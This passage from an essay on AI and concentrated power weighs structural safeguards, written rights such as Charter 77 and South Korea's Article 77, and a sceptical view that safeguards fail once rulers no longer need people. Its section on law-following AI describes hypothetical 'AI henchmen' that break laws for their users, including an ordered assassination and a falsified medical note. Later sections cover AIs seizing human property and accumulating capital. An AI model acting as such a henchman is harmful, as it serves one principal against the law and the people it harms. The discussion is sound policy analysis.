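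Movements with few resources have faced this choice too. Under segregation, the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP), a civil rights organisation, had to decide how much effort to put into winning black southerners access to political power and how much into winning particular rights, such as desegregated schools. Unlike slaveholders, who already had power to protect, the NAACP had to win it first, so its position was closer to that of a public that owns little of the AI economy.

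### When rulers no longer need the defenders

Several of Levinson's mechanisms depend on opponents being able to make trouble, as they still could in the societies he wrote about. A president who shut down Congress today would need thousands of officials to make the new arrangement work. If AI systems could collect taxes and run the agencies, replacing an institution would be much easier. The employee petition in Hall's proposal has a similar weakness. A company that can't easily replace the engineers who sign it has a strong reason to listen. Once AI can do their work, the petition may still have legal force under the contract, but the company can manage without the engineers.

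Voters are unlikely to vote away their own right to vote, so the franchise tends to last within a democracy. As Levinson notes, this does not protect the democracy from someone who overrides elections. A party also protects an independent court because it might lose the next election, but if AI gave one faction a lead it expected to keep, that faction would have no reason to preserve protections for losers.

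People also take many years to build careers and organisations around an institution, so a board created next year would begin with few defenders outside its own membership. This is a reason to start soon, and to give new powers to bodies that already have strong supporters, such as legislatures and courts, instead of relying entirely on new ones.

Reciprocity is the mechanism most likely to survive automation. Two institutions with AI systems of similar strength could still harm each other, so each might keep to the rules. But this balance could leave everyone else unprotected, as the Senate rule did. The public would benefit only if it had some of the power itself, through property, its own AI systems, or keys held by people it can choose and remove.

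Even then, supporters of putting structure first have not yet explained who would enforce a shareholder's claim, or punish an attempt to break a lock, once a ruler no longer needs soldiers or workers.

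## The case for written rights

A board's veto and a shareholder's claim both depend on people refusing to help a ruler override them. Each person has to guess whether the others will refuse too, and defenders of written rights argue that a public text makes that guess easier.

### How a written line changes expectations

In the invented game where a ruler seizes property from group B, B loses 10 if it submits, 12 if it resists alone, and 2 if group A resists as well. If B thinks A will join in with probability *q*, it expects to lose 2*q* + 12(1 − *q*), or 12 − 10*q*, by resisting. That is less than 10 when *q* is above 0.2, so B will resist if it thinks the chance of help is better than one in five.

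Suppose nobody has settled what counts as a violation, and the ruler calls the seizure an emergency tax. Some members of A accept this. Others think it is theft but doubt that many people agree with them. The ruler puts the chance of joint resistance at 0.15, so his expected loss is 0.15 × 50, or 7.5. He stands to gain 10, so he takes the property.

Now suppose the country has a constitution, familiar to everyone from school, that forbids any seizure without a vote of the assembly. If the ruler seizes property without a vote, both groups can see that he has broken the rule, and each knows that the other can see it. This is the only change, since nobody is better armed or less afraid of the police. If it raises the chance of joint resistance to 0.6, his expected loss rises to 30 and he leaves the property alone.

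The clause has become a focal point. The economist Thomas Schelling introduced the idea in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), where he asked people where and when they would meet someone in New York if the two couldn't communicate. Most chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. The booth's only special merit as a meeting place was that each person expected the other to think of it.

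The political theorist Russell Hardin applied this reasoning to constitutions in *Why a Constitution?* (1989). He argued that constitutions, which are commonly seen as contracts, are more like conventions such as driving on the right. Contracts usually need an outside enforcer, because each side can gain by taking what the other provides and giving nothing back. A convention needs much less enforcement, since anyone who drives on the left risks a crash. Similarly, people who would have preferred a different constitution still go along with the existing one, because changing it would require everyone else to change too.

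The comparison to drivers is limited because they all want to avoid crashing, while a ruler and the people he robs want opposite things. Hardin's theory therefore better explains how a ruler's opponents might stay united than why he would restrain himself.

In *Parchment, Equilibria, and Institutions* (2000), the political scientist John Carey argued that writing a rule down changes what people expect of one another, and so can help create the behaviour that later sustains the rule. He was answering the many game theorists who suspect that written rules merely describe what powerful people would have done anyway. If he is right, written rules should matter most where no custom exists yet. No country has a settled custom about whether a president may give police powers to AI agents, so a clear law could give people a shared standard long before a custom formed.

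Wording matters too. People can easily see whether an assembly has voted, but they can argue for years about whether a measure was "necessary".

### Obeying because it is right

Hardin and Carey assume that people watch each other and calculate what serves their interests. Levinson also focused mainly on interests when he asked why a popular president would accept limits in a crisis. The legal scholar Josh Chafetz, in *The Political Animal and the Ethics of Constitutional Commitment*, replied that Levinson had overlooked political morality. Drawing on Aristotle, whose ideas influenced the framers of the US Constitution, Chafetz argued that people accept constitutional limits partly because they feel morally obliged to be ruled by the community's judgement of the public good. A president might obey a limit he could have overridden because he thinks it would be wrong to put his own judgement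 first.

This is hard to test, because a president who obeys from duty looks much like one who fears impeachment. Chafetz claims only that morality explains some constitutional commitment. But even a little moral commitment could have a large effect on coordination. If B thinks A has a one-in-four chance of resisting on principle, *q* is already above 0.2 and B has reason to resist too.

Moral conviction can also help a ruler, since many officers believe they should obey their commander. A public text that sets limits on obedience gives these officers a reason, consistent with their sense of duty, to stop obeying.

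### Charter 77 and the Helsinki Final Act

In August 1975 the United States, Canada, the Soviet Union and almost every country in Europe signed the Helsinki Final Act. Soviet leaders wanted the West to accept Europe's post-war borders, and in return they agreed to a declaration that included respect for human rights. The Act was not a treaty and no court could enforce it, so its promises about rights were an almost purely written safeguard.

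Czechoslovakia's communist government signed the Helsinki Act. In 1976 two United Nations human rights covenants came into force there, and the government printed them in its official collection of laws. The same year, it put members of an underground rock scene on trial. In January 1977 more than 240 people responded with Charter 77, a declaration that cited the covenants and the Helsinki Act and described how the government was violating them. For example, the government had fired people for their opinions and kept young people out of higher education because of their parents' views.

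The signatories included former communists, Catholics and musicians, who would have struggled to agree on a political programme but could agree to ask the government to keep its own promises. The playwright Václav Havel, one of the Charter's first spokesmen, explained in *The Power of the Powerless* (1978) that such a request was awkward for the authorities because they relied on law to make their rule look legitimate, even to their own officials. They therefore could not openly admit that the law meant nothing. The Helsinki Act also provided for follow-up conferences, at which Western diplomats could raise individual cases.

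The government could still punish the people who signed. The philosopher Jan Patočka, another spokesman, died in March 1977 after long police interrogations, and Havel spent almost four years in prison from 1979. Fewer than 2,000 people had signed by the end of 1989. For most of those years the Charter came nowhere near making mass resistance likely, because its readers could also see what happened to those who signed.

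Communist rule in Czechoslovakia collapsed in November 1989, after Mikhail Gorbachev had made clear that Soviet troops would not rescue neighbouring governments. Hundreds of thousands of people demonstrated, and on 27 November workers across the country joined a two-hour general strike. In *The Helsinki Effect* (2001), the political scientist Daniel Thomas argued that the Helsinki norms contributed substantially to the end of communist rule. The Czechoslovak case supports the more limited claim that the texts helped a small opposition form and stay together for twelve years, so that it had leaders ready when the government weakened. But the texts had been in force since 1976, and the government fell only when it lost Soviet support and large numbers of people stopped cooperating. A government with automated factories would have had less to fear from the strike.

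### South Korea's six hours of martial law

South Korea offers a faster and more favourable test. At about 10.30 p.m. on 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on television. A military decree then banned all political activity, including the National Assembly's. But under Article 77 of the constitution, a president must lift martial law if a majority of all the Assembly's members demand it. The Assembly had 300 members, so 151 had to get into the building and vote before soldiers could stop them.

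Thousands of people gathered outside, and some stood in front of military vehicles. The Los Angeles Times' *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon* (2026) describes how lawmakers broke through a blockade of heavily armed soldiers and police to hold a vote on martial law. Members climbed over fences to get in, while their staff piled furniture against the doors and sprayed soldiers with fire extinguishers. At about 1 a.m., 190 members voted unanimously to end it. Yoon announced about three and a half hours later that he would comply.

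Because of Article 77, members knew where to go and how many of them had to be there, so they did not have to debate how to respond or wait for a court. Eighteen members of Yoon's own party voted against martial law, which may have been easier because they were using a power the constitution gave them rather than joining an opposition revolt. Once the vote had passed, any officer who continued the operation would have been defying an explicit rule.

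But the members could vote only because many soldiers and police held back. The head of the army's special forces testified that Yoon had ordered him to break down the doors and drag members out, and that he had not carried out the order. Yoon denied giving the order. A colonel testified that he had told reinforcements not to cross the bridge to the Assembly. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office in April 2025, it said the Assembly had been able to vote quickly thanks to citizens' resistance and the passive way soldiers and police performed their duties.

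Much the same clause had failed in South Korea in May 1980, when troops loyal to General Chun Doo-hwan kept the Assembly's members out before they could meet to discuss lifting martial law. The country had changed in many ways by 2024, including through decades of free elections, so the soldiers' attitude was not the only difference. Still, the earlier failure shows that the clause depended on people being willing to let the members in.

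The two attempts to arrest Yoon, made within a few weeks of each other, provide a second comparison. The Assembly impeached him on 14 December, and a court later issued a warrant to detain him. Associated Press' *South Korean court sentences ex-President Yoon to 7 years* (2026) reports that presidential security forces and parked vehicles blocked dozens of investigators at his residence in early January. A judge later said that Yoon had used these forces "like a private army". The law had not changed by the second attempt, but investigators succeeded because most of the guards stood aside.

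Madison would have expected the text to fail if the public had been as alarmed as the government. He wrote to Jefferson that if a rebellion alarmed both, "no written prohibitions on earth would prevent" the suspension of the right to challenge imprisonment in court. In December 2024 the public did not share the president's alarm. Prosecutors accused Yoon of trying to create alarm, and a pretext for martial law, by sending drones over Pyongyang that October to provoke North Korea. His lawyers said the flights were a response to North Korean balloons carrying rubbish. A lower court sentenced him to 30 years, which an appeals court cut to 23 in December 2026, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea's appellate court cuts ex-president Yoon's sentence to 23 years* (2026). The success of Article 77 is therefore weak evidence of how it would have fared in a real military crisis.

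The other trials may make a future attempt less likely. In February 2026 a court sentenced Yoon to life in prison for insurrection, and he appealed. The court found that he had conspired with his defence minister to subvert the constitutional order by sending troops to parliament, according to CNA's *Seoul court upholds ex-president Yoon's election conviction*. In July the Supreme Court upheld a separate seven-year sentence for offences including using his guards to resist arrest and violating cabinet members' right to deliberate before he declared martial law.

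Courts also punished people who had helped Yoon. The former prime minister, Han Duck-soo, received a 15-year sentence, according to ABC Color's *Un tribunal reduce la condena al exministro de Justicia surcoreano* (2026). An appeals court reduced the former justice minister's sentence but upheld his conviction for taking part in the insurrection, reasoning that a man with his career must have known that martial law was unconstitutional. In one of Yoon's cases, the Seoul High Court ruled that officials do not have to follow unlawful instructions, according to The Korea Herald's *Yoon Suk Yeol's sentence rises to 7 years in prison on appeal*. An official who receives such an order now has a written ground for refusing and a recent example of what may happen if he obeys.

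### AI agents that refuse unlawful orders

None of this would deter a machine with no fear of prison or sense of duty. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan et al., 2025) proposes designing AI agents that refuse to break the law even when the person in charge tells them to. It defines AI agents as systems that can do anything a human expert can do at a computer. The paper compares its proposal to existing rules for people. Soldiers have a duty to disobey some unlawful orders, even from the commander-in-chief, and employees have no duty to carry out illegal instructions.

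They contrast law-following agents with what they call "AI henchmen". A henchman is loyal to its user. It avoids crimes that are likely to cause the user trouble and commits others if they are useful. In one of their scenarios, set in 2032, a president who is losing an election secretly orders a team of military AI agents to assassinate her opponent. Human officers might refuse because they thought the order was wrong or feared prosecution, but henchmen would have neither reason to refuse.

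Suing after a government's AI agent breaks the law would often be useless. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a prison warden who fakes a doctor's note to deny a prisoner his medicine, and the prisoner loses his eyesight. Under American law, the prisoner could sue the warden. If an AI agent ran the prison and did the same, he might have nobody to sue, because the agent is not a legal person and the state may be immune. More than forty scholars discussed the proposal at a workshop in Cambridge in August 2025. Few of them disputed that the threat of liability would restrain a government's AI agents less than its human agents, according to *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026).

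The proposal emphasizes central parts of criminal and constitutional law, and agents that exercise government power. It does not require the agents to obey every law perfectly. Current AI systems can already read and reason about laws written in ordinary language, so engineers would not have to translate statutes into code.

If law-following agents worked as designed, they would remove much of the coordination problem. A soldier has to guess whether other soldiers will refuse an illegal order, but a thousand copies of a law-following agent would probably all refuse it. A written law would then have defenders whose resistance did not depend on courage or on anyone's need for human labour.

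The same uniformity makes the agents vulnerable to whoever trains them. A president who wants a more obedient army has to replace its officers, which takes time and attracts attention. A government that controlled the training of its AI agents might change all of them in one update or switch to a different model.

O'Keefe and colleagues don't claim that training alone would make an AI agent permanently law-abiding, so they suggest legal duties for anyone who develops, possesses, deploys or uses one. A government agency would have to show that an agent followed the law before using it in a sensitive role. Courts could cancel directives that came from henchmen. Other government agents could refuse to deal with any agent that lacked proof of compliance, and AI chips could be designed to run only agents with a certificate. A president who wanted a henchman would then need a developer willing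 to break the law and a way around the compliance checks and the chip restrictions.

These measures would help most against an official who wanted to misuse AI while the rest of the state still worked. They would help much less against a ruler who already controlled the legislature, because he could change the laws the agents follow. Law-following agents in communist Czechoslovakia would have had to choose between the human rights covenants and the criminal laws that the government used against its critics, and the government's courts would have told them which to follow.

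Judges could be a weak point even in a democracy. O'Keefe and colleagues worry that a single district judge might be able to change how every law-following agent interprets a law. They also leave open whether an agent should be able to reject the president's reading of the law, which normally binds the executive branch. If it can't, a president could authorise an abuse by having his lawyers declare it legal. If he also appoints the people who run the tests, they could certify a model that obeys him.

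## The sceptical case: safeguards last only while people are needed

Sceptics think a ruler who no longer needs people could get around any safeguard, whether it is written, like a law about AI agents, or structural, like shares, vetoes and keys. A court ruling protects a shareholder because police will enforce it, and a ruler tolerates a rival's veto because people would turn on him if he ignored it. If machines did the policing and nobody could turn on him, he could ignore the ruling and the veto as easily as a bill of rights.

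### A state that no longer needs its citizens

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways people influence institutions. People control them openly, for example by voting and choosing what to buy. They also have leverage, because institutions can't function without their cooperation.

AI could weaken both kinds of influence. Besides replacing workers and soldiers, AI systems might draft and interpret more of the law, until it became too complicated for people to challenge without an AI system's help. This could happen without a coup, and elections could continue while governments increasingly ignored the results. David Duvenaud, a co-author, called liberal democracy a historical "aberration" in an interview with Robert Wiblin, because he thinks it emerged when states needed educated, free citizens in order to compete with other states.

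Kulveit and colleagues warn that if the state responded by sharing out the income from AI, it would gain leverage over its citizens, since people who live on a government payment have good reason not to anger the government.

Countries that live on oil offer a partial precedent. *Position* claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments have spent heavily on public jobs, subsidies and health care. The Gulf states are better evidence that a government can look after people without letting them choose who governs.

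### Which causes of democracy would disappear

If democracy arose because rulers needed people, the historical record should show it. Von Knebel reviewed the evidence for each explanation of democracy's rise, then asked how automation would affect each one.

| Explanation | How strong von Knebel finds the evidence | Likely effect of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Economic growth and greater equality | Strong correlation with democracy, but causes run in both directions | Growth continues, but ownership may become more concentrated |
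| Rulers' fear of revolt | Weak | Surveillance and better weapons make revolt less threatening, unless drones spread widely |
| Need for mass armies and war taxes | Fairly good, since most European suffrage laws came around major wars | Armies need fewer people, though taxpayers may keep some influence |
| Need for educated workers | Some support, but individual employers gained little | Employers need fewer skilled people, though AI development still needs some |
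| Faster innovation in democracies | Disputed: a study of 132 countries found a link and other studies found none | AI does more of the research in every kind of state |
| Success in war | Impressive record, but democracies may simply choose their wars more carefully | Motivated soldiers matter less |
| Better use of information | Rests largely on the failures of Soviet planning | Autocracies can process information centrally, so this advantage is the likeliest to vanish |

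The need for soldiers is among the better-supported explanations for why rulers shared power, and automation could directly reduce that need. Fear of revolt is the least supported. This weakens the sceptical case in one way, because if rulers never feared revolt much, losing the ability to revolt would harm the public less than the game-theory models imply. But the case is stronger if rulers shared power mainly because they needed people's help, since automation would remove that reason.

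The conditions that create a democracy may still differ from those that sustain it. Britain stopped calling up conscripts in 1960 and the United States ended its draft in 1973, but neither country took the vote away from the people it no longer conscripted. A sceptic can reply that both still needed those people as workers and taxpayers. No historical case shows what happens when a state stops needing people in all roles at once. Von Knebel also acknowledges that democracy is too recent to provide large samples.

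Wealth may not help much either. Research that von Knebel cites found that economic development makes a democracy less likely to start sliding towards autocracy, but gives no protection once the slide has begun. Only about a fifth of the democracies that began to slide avoided a breakdown. He also suggests that autocrats who provided basic services, as Gulf rulers do, might be unusually secure because they would have popular support.

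### How long the invented ruler would comply

The invented ruler gains 10 by breaking a rule and loses 50 if the groups topple him, so he complies as long as the chance of joint resistance is above 0.2. A familiar constitution raised that chance to 0.6. Suppose the groups' power to resist comes entirely from doing essential work, such as growing food, driving lorries and policing the streets. If AI has taken over a share *s* of that work, and the chance of resistance falls in proportion, he complies only while

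0.6(1 − *s*) > 0.2, which means *s* < 2/3.

When AI does half the essential work, his expected loss is still 15 and he complies. At 70 per cent it falls to 9, so he breaks the rule, however firmly people believe in the constitution.

A key that stops him six times out of ten lowers his expected gain to 4. With both the key and the constitution, he complies until AI does about 87 per cent of the work. The sceptic doubts that the key would stay that reliable, because the officials who hold it can refuse him only while he needs the people who would defend them. If the key's chance of stopping him also falls in proportion to automation, he stops complying when AI does about 72 per cent of the work, only slightly later than with the constitution alone. How much a structural safeguard adds therefore depends heavily on whether it would still work once he no longer needs the labour of the people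 who support it.

However, leverage may not decline in proportion to automation. According to the essay *When The Future Doesn't Need Us*, a group has power if it can coordinate and can either fight or do vital work. A strike by every podcaster in the world would achieve nothing, so everyone could have a job and still have no leverage. But although services make up about 80 per cent of the French economy, strikes in the other 20 per cent can still paralyse the country.

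If the last few lorry drivers and dockers could stop everything, the chance of resistance might stay near 0.6 until automation was almost complete, then collapse. The public would have more time but less warning. A small group of vital workers would also be cheaper for the ruler to buy off. The essay acknowledges that this version of the argument is hard to falsify, because a sceptic can always explain a surviving democracy by pointing to work that AI hasn't yet taken over.

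### How owners could keep their shares and lose control

Shares pay dividends even to people who do no work, but Beren Millidge (2024) argues in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* that human owners could still lose control of an AI economy, even if the courts protected every share. He compares them to the landed aristocrats who owned most capital and controlled politics when the Industrial Revolution began. Within one or two centuries, the aristocrats had lost most of their relative power, in many countries without violence.

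The aristocrats' wealth was in farmland, while the new fortunes came from factories and railways. The aristocrats couldn't protect themselves by investing across the whole economy, because much of the growth came from new firms that outsiders had little chance to invest in. Industrialists also knew better than landowners what a site was worth to a factory, so they could keep much of the profit. Millidge expects investors in AI companies to have the same difficulties, and to know much less about those companies than the AI systems running them do.

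Rapid growth makes the problem worse. If newcomers take 1 per cent of the original owners' share of the economy in each round of investment, the owners still have about half their original share after 69 rounds, but if newcomers take half each time, the owners have less than 1 per cent of it after seven. Millidge thinks incumbents have historically kept less than half of the new value.

In Millidge's scenario, the newcomers are AI systems that accumulate capital for themselves. The law doesn't currently let AI systems own property, and Millidge wants to prevent independent AI populations from emerging. But the newcomers could instead be human founders, like the industrialists who overtook the aristocrats. Small shareholders would then have little say over the economy even if AI systems owned nothing.

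Millidge thinks most people might still become much richer, and that humans would probably keep political power longer than economic power. He expects governments to pass on some of the wealth through the welfare state. If he is right, the vote would protect people for longer than their shares would, which is an argument against putting ownership first.

### What pensioners show about the unneeded

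Nearly every developed country already makes large transfers to people whose labour it doesn't consider very valuable, including disabled people and especially the elderly. Trammell and Ho (2026) make this point in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, which compares ways to share income from artificial general intelligence (AGI), here meaning AI and robots that could take many people's jobs. They think such transfers could continue indefinitely. If one rich citizen cheats on his taxes, the others' taxes fund the legal system that makes him pay, and they keep paying because they would face the same punishment if they stopped.

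This arrangement doesn't require the recipients to threaten anyone. But Trammell and Ho recognise that the same logic could support a world with no welfare policy, in which robot owners give money to everyone else each year because each owner refuses to cooperate with owners who don't give. They know of nobody who proposes relying on such gifts. A shock or a new bargain among the wealthy could end them.

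Whether pensions support their reply depends on why governments pay them. Older people can vote, but *Social Security and Democracy* (Mulligan, Gil and Sala-i-Martin, 2010) found only a weak relationship between democracy and the size of pension budgets. It used cross-country comparisons and case studies from South America and southern Europe, and found that countries with very different political histories could end up with the same policy. An earlier version of the paper reported that democracies, if anything, spent slightly less of their national income on pensions than similar nondemocracies.

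The same economists compared 142 countries from 1960 to 1990 in *Do Democracies Have Different Public Policies than Nondemocracies?* (2003). Marginal Revolution's *How and why does democracy matter?* (2003) reports that they found little difference in how democracies and autocracies divided their budgets, but that autocracies were more likely to restrict free speech, use the death penalty and spend on the military. If people lost the vote, their freedom might therefore be at greater risk than their pensions.

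These findings suggest that voting can't be the whole explanation, which supports Trammell and Ho's argument. But the autocracies also needed workers, and a pension is partly a delayed wage. If a government stopped paying pensions, current workers would have less reason to trust its promises, and many would have to support their parents themselves. These are reasons for a government that needs workers to keep paying pensions, and full automation would weaken them.

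People disabled from birth are a better test, because many have never worked and so earned no delayed wage. Governments in rich countries support them anyway. Some have working relatives who would object if the payments stopped, but compassion probably matters too. People disabled from birth are also a small share of the population, so supporting them costs relatively little. After full automation almost everyone would need support, though a much larger economy might make that affordable. Even then, people could receive a generous income but have no way to remove the government that paid it.

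### Whether the strong would respect property

Guive Assadi replies in *The case for AI property rights*, which argues that AI systems with property of their own would have a selfish reason to leave human property alone, even without compassion. An earlier paper by Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, *AI Rights for Human Safety*, proposed legal rights for AIs so that they and humans could make repeated, mutually beneficial trades. Assadi's argument doesn't require AIs to want human labour, so it could still apply if people lived entirely on rents and dividends.

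Assadi asks why the rest of the United States doesn't seize Alaska's property, worth about $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the constitution and would easily win a war. He thinks the main reason they hold back is that everyone else would wonder who was next, and would work and invest less. On the AXRP podcast episode *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, he gives Soviet Russia as an example. After the Bolsheviks took over most factories and land, industrial output fell by about 80 per cent and the grain harvest by about 40 per cent. A civil war was also under way, so the seizures can't account for the whole collapse.

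Daniel Filan, the podcast's host, objected that AIs could tell owners who do useful work from owners who do none, and take everything from the idle ones without alarming the rest. Assadi answered that an AI would expect newer models to make it obsolete too, so it wouldn't want a rule that the obsolete lose their property. Even the most advanced AIs might leave that property alone in case weaker AIs stopped working or demanded higher wages.

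Japan's land reform after the Second World War supports Filan's objection. Under American occupation, the government bought out absentee landlords with payments that inflation had made almost worthless, then sold the land to the tenants who farmed it. The economy grew rapidly over the next two decades. Investors apparently didn't expect to lose their factories next, perhaps because the government had clearly limited the reform to one kind of owner. In an automated economy, humans might be singled out in a similar way, without other owners fearing for their property.

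Assadi says his argument would fail if one AI were so far ahead that it needed nobody else, or if AIs coordinated so well that they could rob humans without endangering one another's property. He considers the British colonisation of Tasmania the most plausible case in which taking everything served the conquerors' interests. He therefore thinks human property would be safer if AIs joined the economy gradually, and puts the chance of a sudden explosion in AI software at 5 to 10 per cent. Even if he is right, his argument applies only to people who own something, and it does not address the gradual loss of control that Millidge describes.

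### What the sceptic has to show

The safeguards would all fail only if labour lost its value and the public couldn't build another source of leverage in time. *How to Count AIs* (2026) gives a simple reason for optimism: people will still be able to vote and regulate AI. But the sceptic doubts that rulers would keep honouring votes from people they didn't need.

Trammell and Ho describe a more direct alternative. The state could give each citizen some valuable equipment, which the citizen could direct, shut down or even destroy using a built-in device. Citizens could then switch off machines much as workers now withdraw their labour, so the chance of resistance in the invented example need not fall as AI takes over more work. Trammell and Ho warn that fitting such devices to critical infrastructure could be immensely dangerous if done badly. A ruler might also secretly build machines without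 the devices. The sceptic would need to explain why citizens couldn't detect those machines and respond while their own devices still worked.

Timing is the other difficulty for the sceptical case. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises Kulveit and colleagues for describing a society that slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He compares reactions to AI with a bank run, in which customers who believe a bank will fail withdraw their money and make it fail. People who expect to lose their leverage might likewise mobilise while they still have it. He uses history to suggest possibilities, but doesn't estimate how likely resistance is to succeed. Rulers can also look ahead, and might automate the police before the public acts. The sceptic has to show that rulers would succeed before the public could build any new kind of leverage.

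## The case against many vetoes

If every citizen could switch off some valuable machine, as Trammell and Ho suggest, citizens would hold millions of small vetoes over a ruler, but also over an elected government trying to stop an epidemic. Critics argue that many vetoes can weaken a state until it can't protect anyone, including the people who hold them. Their standard example is the Polish-Lithuanian Commonwealth, where for more than a century one member of parliament could stop all national legislation.

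### The liberum veto

The Commonwealth's nobles, about a tenth of the population, met in local assemblies to choose deputies to the national parliament, the Sejm. From 1505 a national law needed the agreement of the king, the senate and the chamber of deputies. The chamber sought unanimity because nobles regarded one another as equals and thought outvoting even one district violated that equality.

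The liberum veto worked in the Sejm for a long time. According to ldkistorija.lt's *Liberum veto*, deputies from each province met to settle their differences, and an objection counted as the request of a whole district, not one man's opinion. Colleagues persuaded or intimidated many lone objectors into giving way. If an objector held out, only the law he opposed failed.

In March 1652 Władysław Siciński, a deputy in the Sejm, the Polish parliament, objected to extending the session beyond its legal time limit, then left. The marshal, who chaired the chamber, ordered a search for him, hoping he would change his mind. After waiting nearly two days, the marshal closed the session with nothing passed, according to the Polish magazine Teologia Polityczna. In 1669 a deputy broke up a Sejm before its time had run out, and in 1688 one collapsed before the deputies had even elected a marshal. A session's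 laws took effect together at the end, so anyone who ended it early destroyed everything it had agreed. A single deputy's right to do this became known as the liberum veto, Latin for "free veto".

Half the Sejms held under King John III Sobieski (1674–1696) failed because of vetoes. Under his successor, Augustus II, only 8 of 18 Sejms passed any laws, and in the next thirty years only one did. Between 1573 and 1763, 53 of about 150 Sejms passed nothing, and vetoes caused 32 of those failures.

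The king could not rule by decree or impose new taxes without the Sejm, so the central government's revenue fell while neighbouring states grew richer and stronger. Local assemblies took over much of the governing, and the greatest landowners, known as magnates, dominated them. The nobles had defended the veto as protection against a powerful king, but it left many of them under the magnates' power.

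### Foreign governments that defended the veto

A foreign government that wanted to stop the Sejm needed to bribe only one deputy. Historians attribute 11 of the disruptions between 1697 and 1763 to Russia, and seven each to Prussia and France.

The veto could also keep Poland from finding allies. In *The Polish-Lithuanian Commonwealth in Eighteenth-Century Alliance Treaties of the Neighbouring Countries, 1720–72*, Kordel describes an alliance that Augustus II signed in Vienna in 1719 with the Austrian emperor and George I, who ruled both Britain and Hanover. His allies promised to help push Russian troops out of Poland and protect its territory, but only if the Sejm ratified the treaty. The Sejm never ratified it because the session was broken up, largely by Russian and Prussian diplomats.

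In February 1720 Russia and Prussia agreed to preserve the Polish nobles' "liberties", mainly the veto, the election of kings and a limit on the size of the army. The limit was 24,000 soldiers, though Poland had money for only about 12,000. The two powers made similar promises in treaties up to 1772.

Madison wanted a safeguard's defenders to have both the means and the motive to preserve it. The liberum veto had such defenders in Russia and Prussia. It was close to self-enforcing, since anyone who tried to abolish it faced opposition from Polish conservatives and foreign armies. But a safeguard can be very hard to abolish and still fail the people it was meant to protect.

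When the throne fell vacant in 1763, Polish reformers hoped to abolish or limit the veto. Russia tried to save it and to become the guarantor of the Polish constitution, as *Russian Efforts to Preserve the Liberum Veto* (2004) recounts. The reformers won majority voting on most economic and tax questions, but conservatives with foreign backing secured a new legal guarantee of the veto in 1768. Four years later, Russia, Prussia and Austria seized large parts of the country. The constitution of 3 May 1791 abolished the veto, and Russia invaded the following year. The Polish parliament ratified a second partition under duress in 1793, and a third ended the state in 1795.

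### Did the veto cause the collapse?

The Sejm could avoid the veto by meeting as a confederation, a sworn and often armed league of nobles that the law recognised. A Sejm that met this way could decide by majority, and reformers used the procedure to pass the 1791 constitution. But it was a poor substitute for ordinary majority voting, because politicians had to organise a league before they could govern. Majority voting also could not save a country under foreign occupation. The Sejm that accepted the partition of 1793 was a confederation too.

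Roháč (2008), in *The unanimity rule and religious fractionalisation in the Polish-Lithuanian Republic*, argues that the veto's main effect was to secure religious freedom and domestic peace in a deeply divided country, when religious wars were common elsewhere in Europe. He doubts that the veto alone destroyed the state, though he thinks unanimity was a bad rule for defence, especially in a national emergency.

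Other research treats the veto partly as a symptom. *Incredible commitment* (2025) uses the family trees of senators to trace the rise of an oligarchy. It argues that the most powerful families had so much influence of their own that they no longer had an interest in keeping the state going, and that the king was too weak to settle their disputes. If so, they might have found other ways to paralyse the Sejm even without the veto. *The Curious evolution of the "liberum veto"* (2012) gives the veto itself a larger role. Nobles first used it to stop a king from changing the constitution illegally, but their opponents copied the tactic for their own ends.

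Sweden's parliament introduced majority voting around 1720 and dominated the country's politics until King Gustavus III seized power in 1772 (Szijártó, Blockmans and Kontler, *Parliamentarism in Northern and East-Central Europe in the Long Eighteenth Century*, 2025). Majority voting did not protect parliamentary rule from a coup, but Sweden remained independent. The comparison with Poland is inconclusive, because Poland had more dangerous neighbours.

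Russia and Prussia wanted Poland to be weak, and they repeatedly promised each other in treaties to keep its veto in place. These treaties are the best evidence that the veto did serious harm. The two powers also relied on Poland's elected kings, its small army and their own troops, so the veto was probably one of several major causes of Poland's weakness.

### The cost of getting everyone to agree

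In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock set out a general way to choose a voting rule. They distinguish two costs that a person can expect from collective decisions. External costs are the harms that other people's decisions impose on that person, such as a tax that a majority passes over the person's objections. Decision-making costs are the time and effort the person spends reaching an agreement.

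If *k* is the number of people who must agree, external costs fall as *k* rises, because it becomes harder for others to act against someone's wishes. Decision-making costs rise, often steeply near unanimity, because each remaining person can hold out for a better deal. The best rule minimises

*E(k)* + *D(k)*,

where *E* is the external cost and *D* the decision-making cost. Dictatorship is the cheapest way to reach decisions, as they acknowledge in the chapter *The Costs of Decision-Making*, but everyone else must live with what the dictator decides.

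An invented example with 150 deputies shows how the best rule can change in an emergency. Here *D* includes the harm from delay, and the last column triples it.

| Deputies who must agree | External cost | Decision-making cost | Total in ordinary times | Total in an emergency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 76 | 40 | 10 | 50 | 70 |
| 100 | 20 | 20 | 40 | 80 |
| 150 | 0 | 90 | 90 | 270 |

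In ordinary times the deputies do best with a two-thirds rule, and even unanimity is slightly better than dictatorship. In an emergency a simple majority is best, and unanimity is much worse than dictatorship. People stuck with a unanimity rule may then support someone who promises to abolish it.

Even for unanimity, zero is too low an estimate of the harm people bear. In another chapter, *The Rule of Unanimity*, Buchanan and Tullock point out that people who fail to take useful joint action continue to bear a harm they could have removed. A Polish deputy, for example, could veto a tax for the army and leave the country open to an invasion that a larger army might have prevented.

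Unanimity is also hard to reach in a large group even when nearly everyone is willing. Suppose each of 150 deputies has a 0.99 chance of consenting to a bill, and they decide independently. The chance that all of them consent is

0.99¹⁵⁰ ≈ 0.22.

The bill therefore fails almost four times out of five. If an objection to any bill destroys the whole session, as it could in Poland, a session with three such bills has only about a 1 per cent chance of succeeding. For a single bill to pass nine times out of ten, each deputy would have to consent with probability 0.9993.

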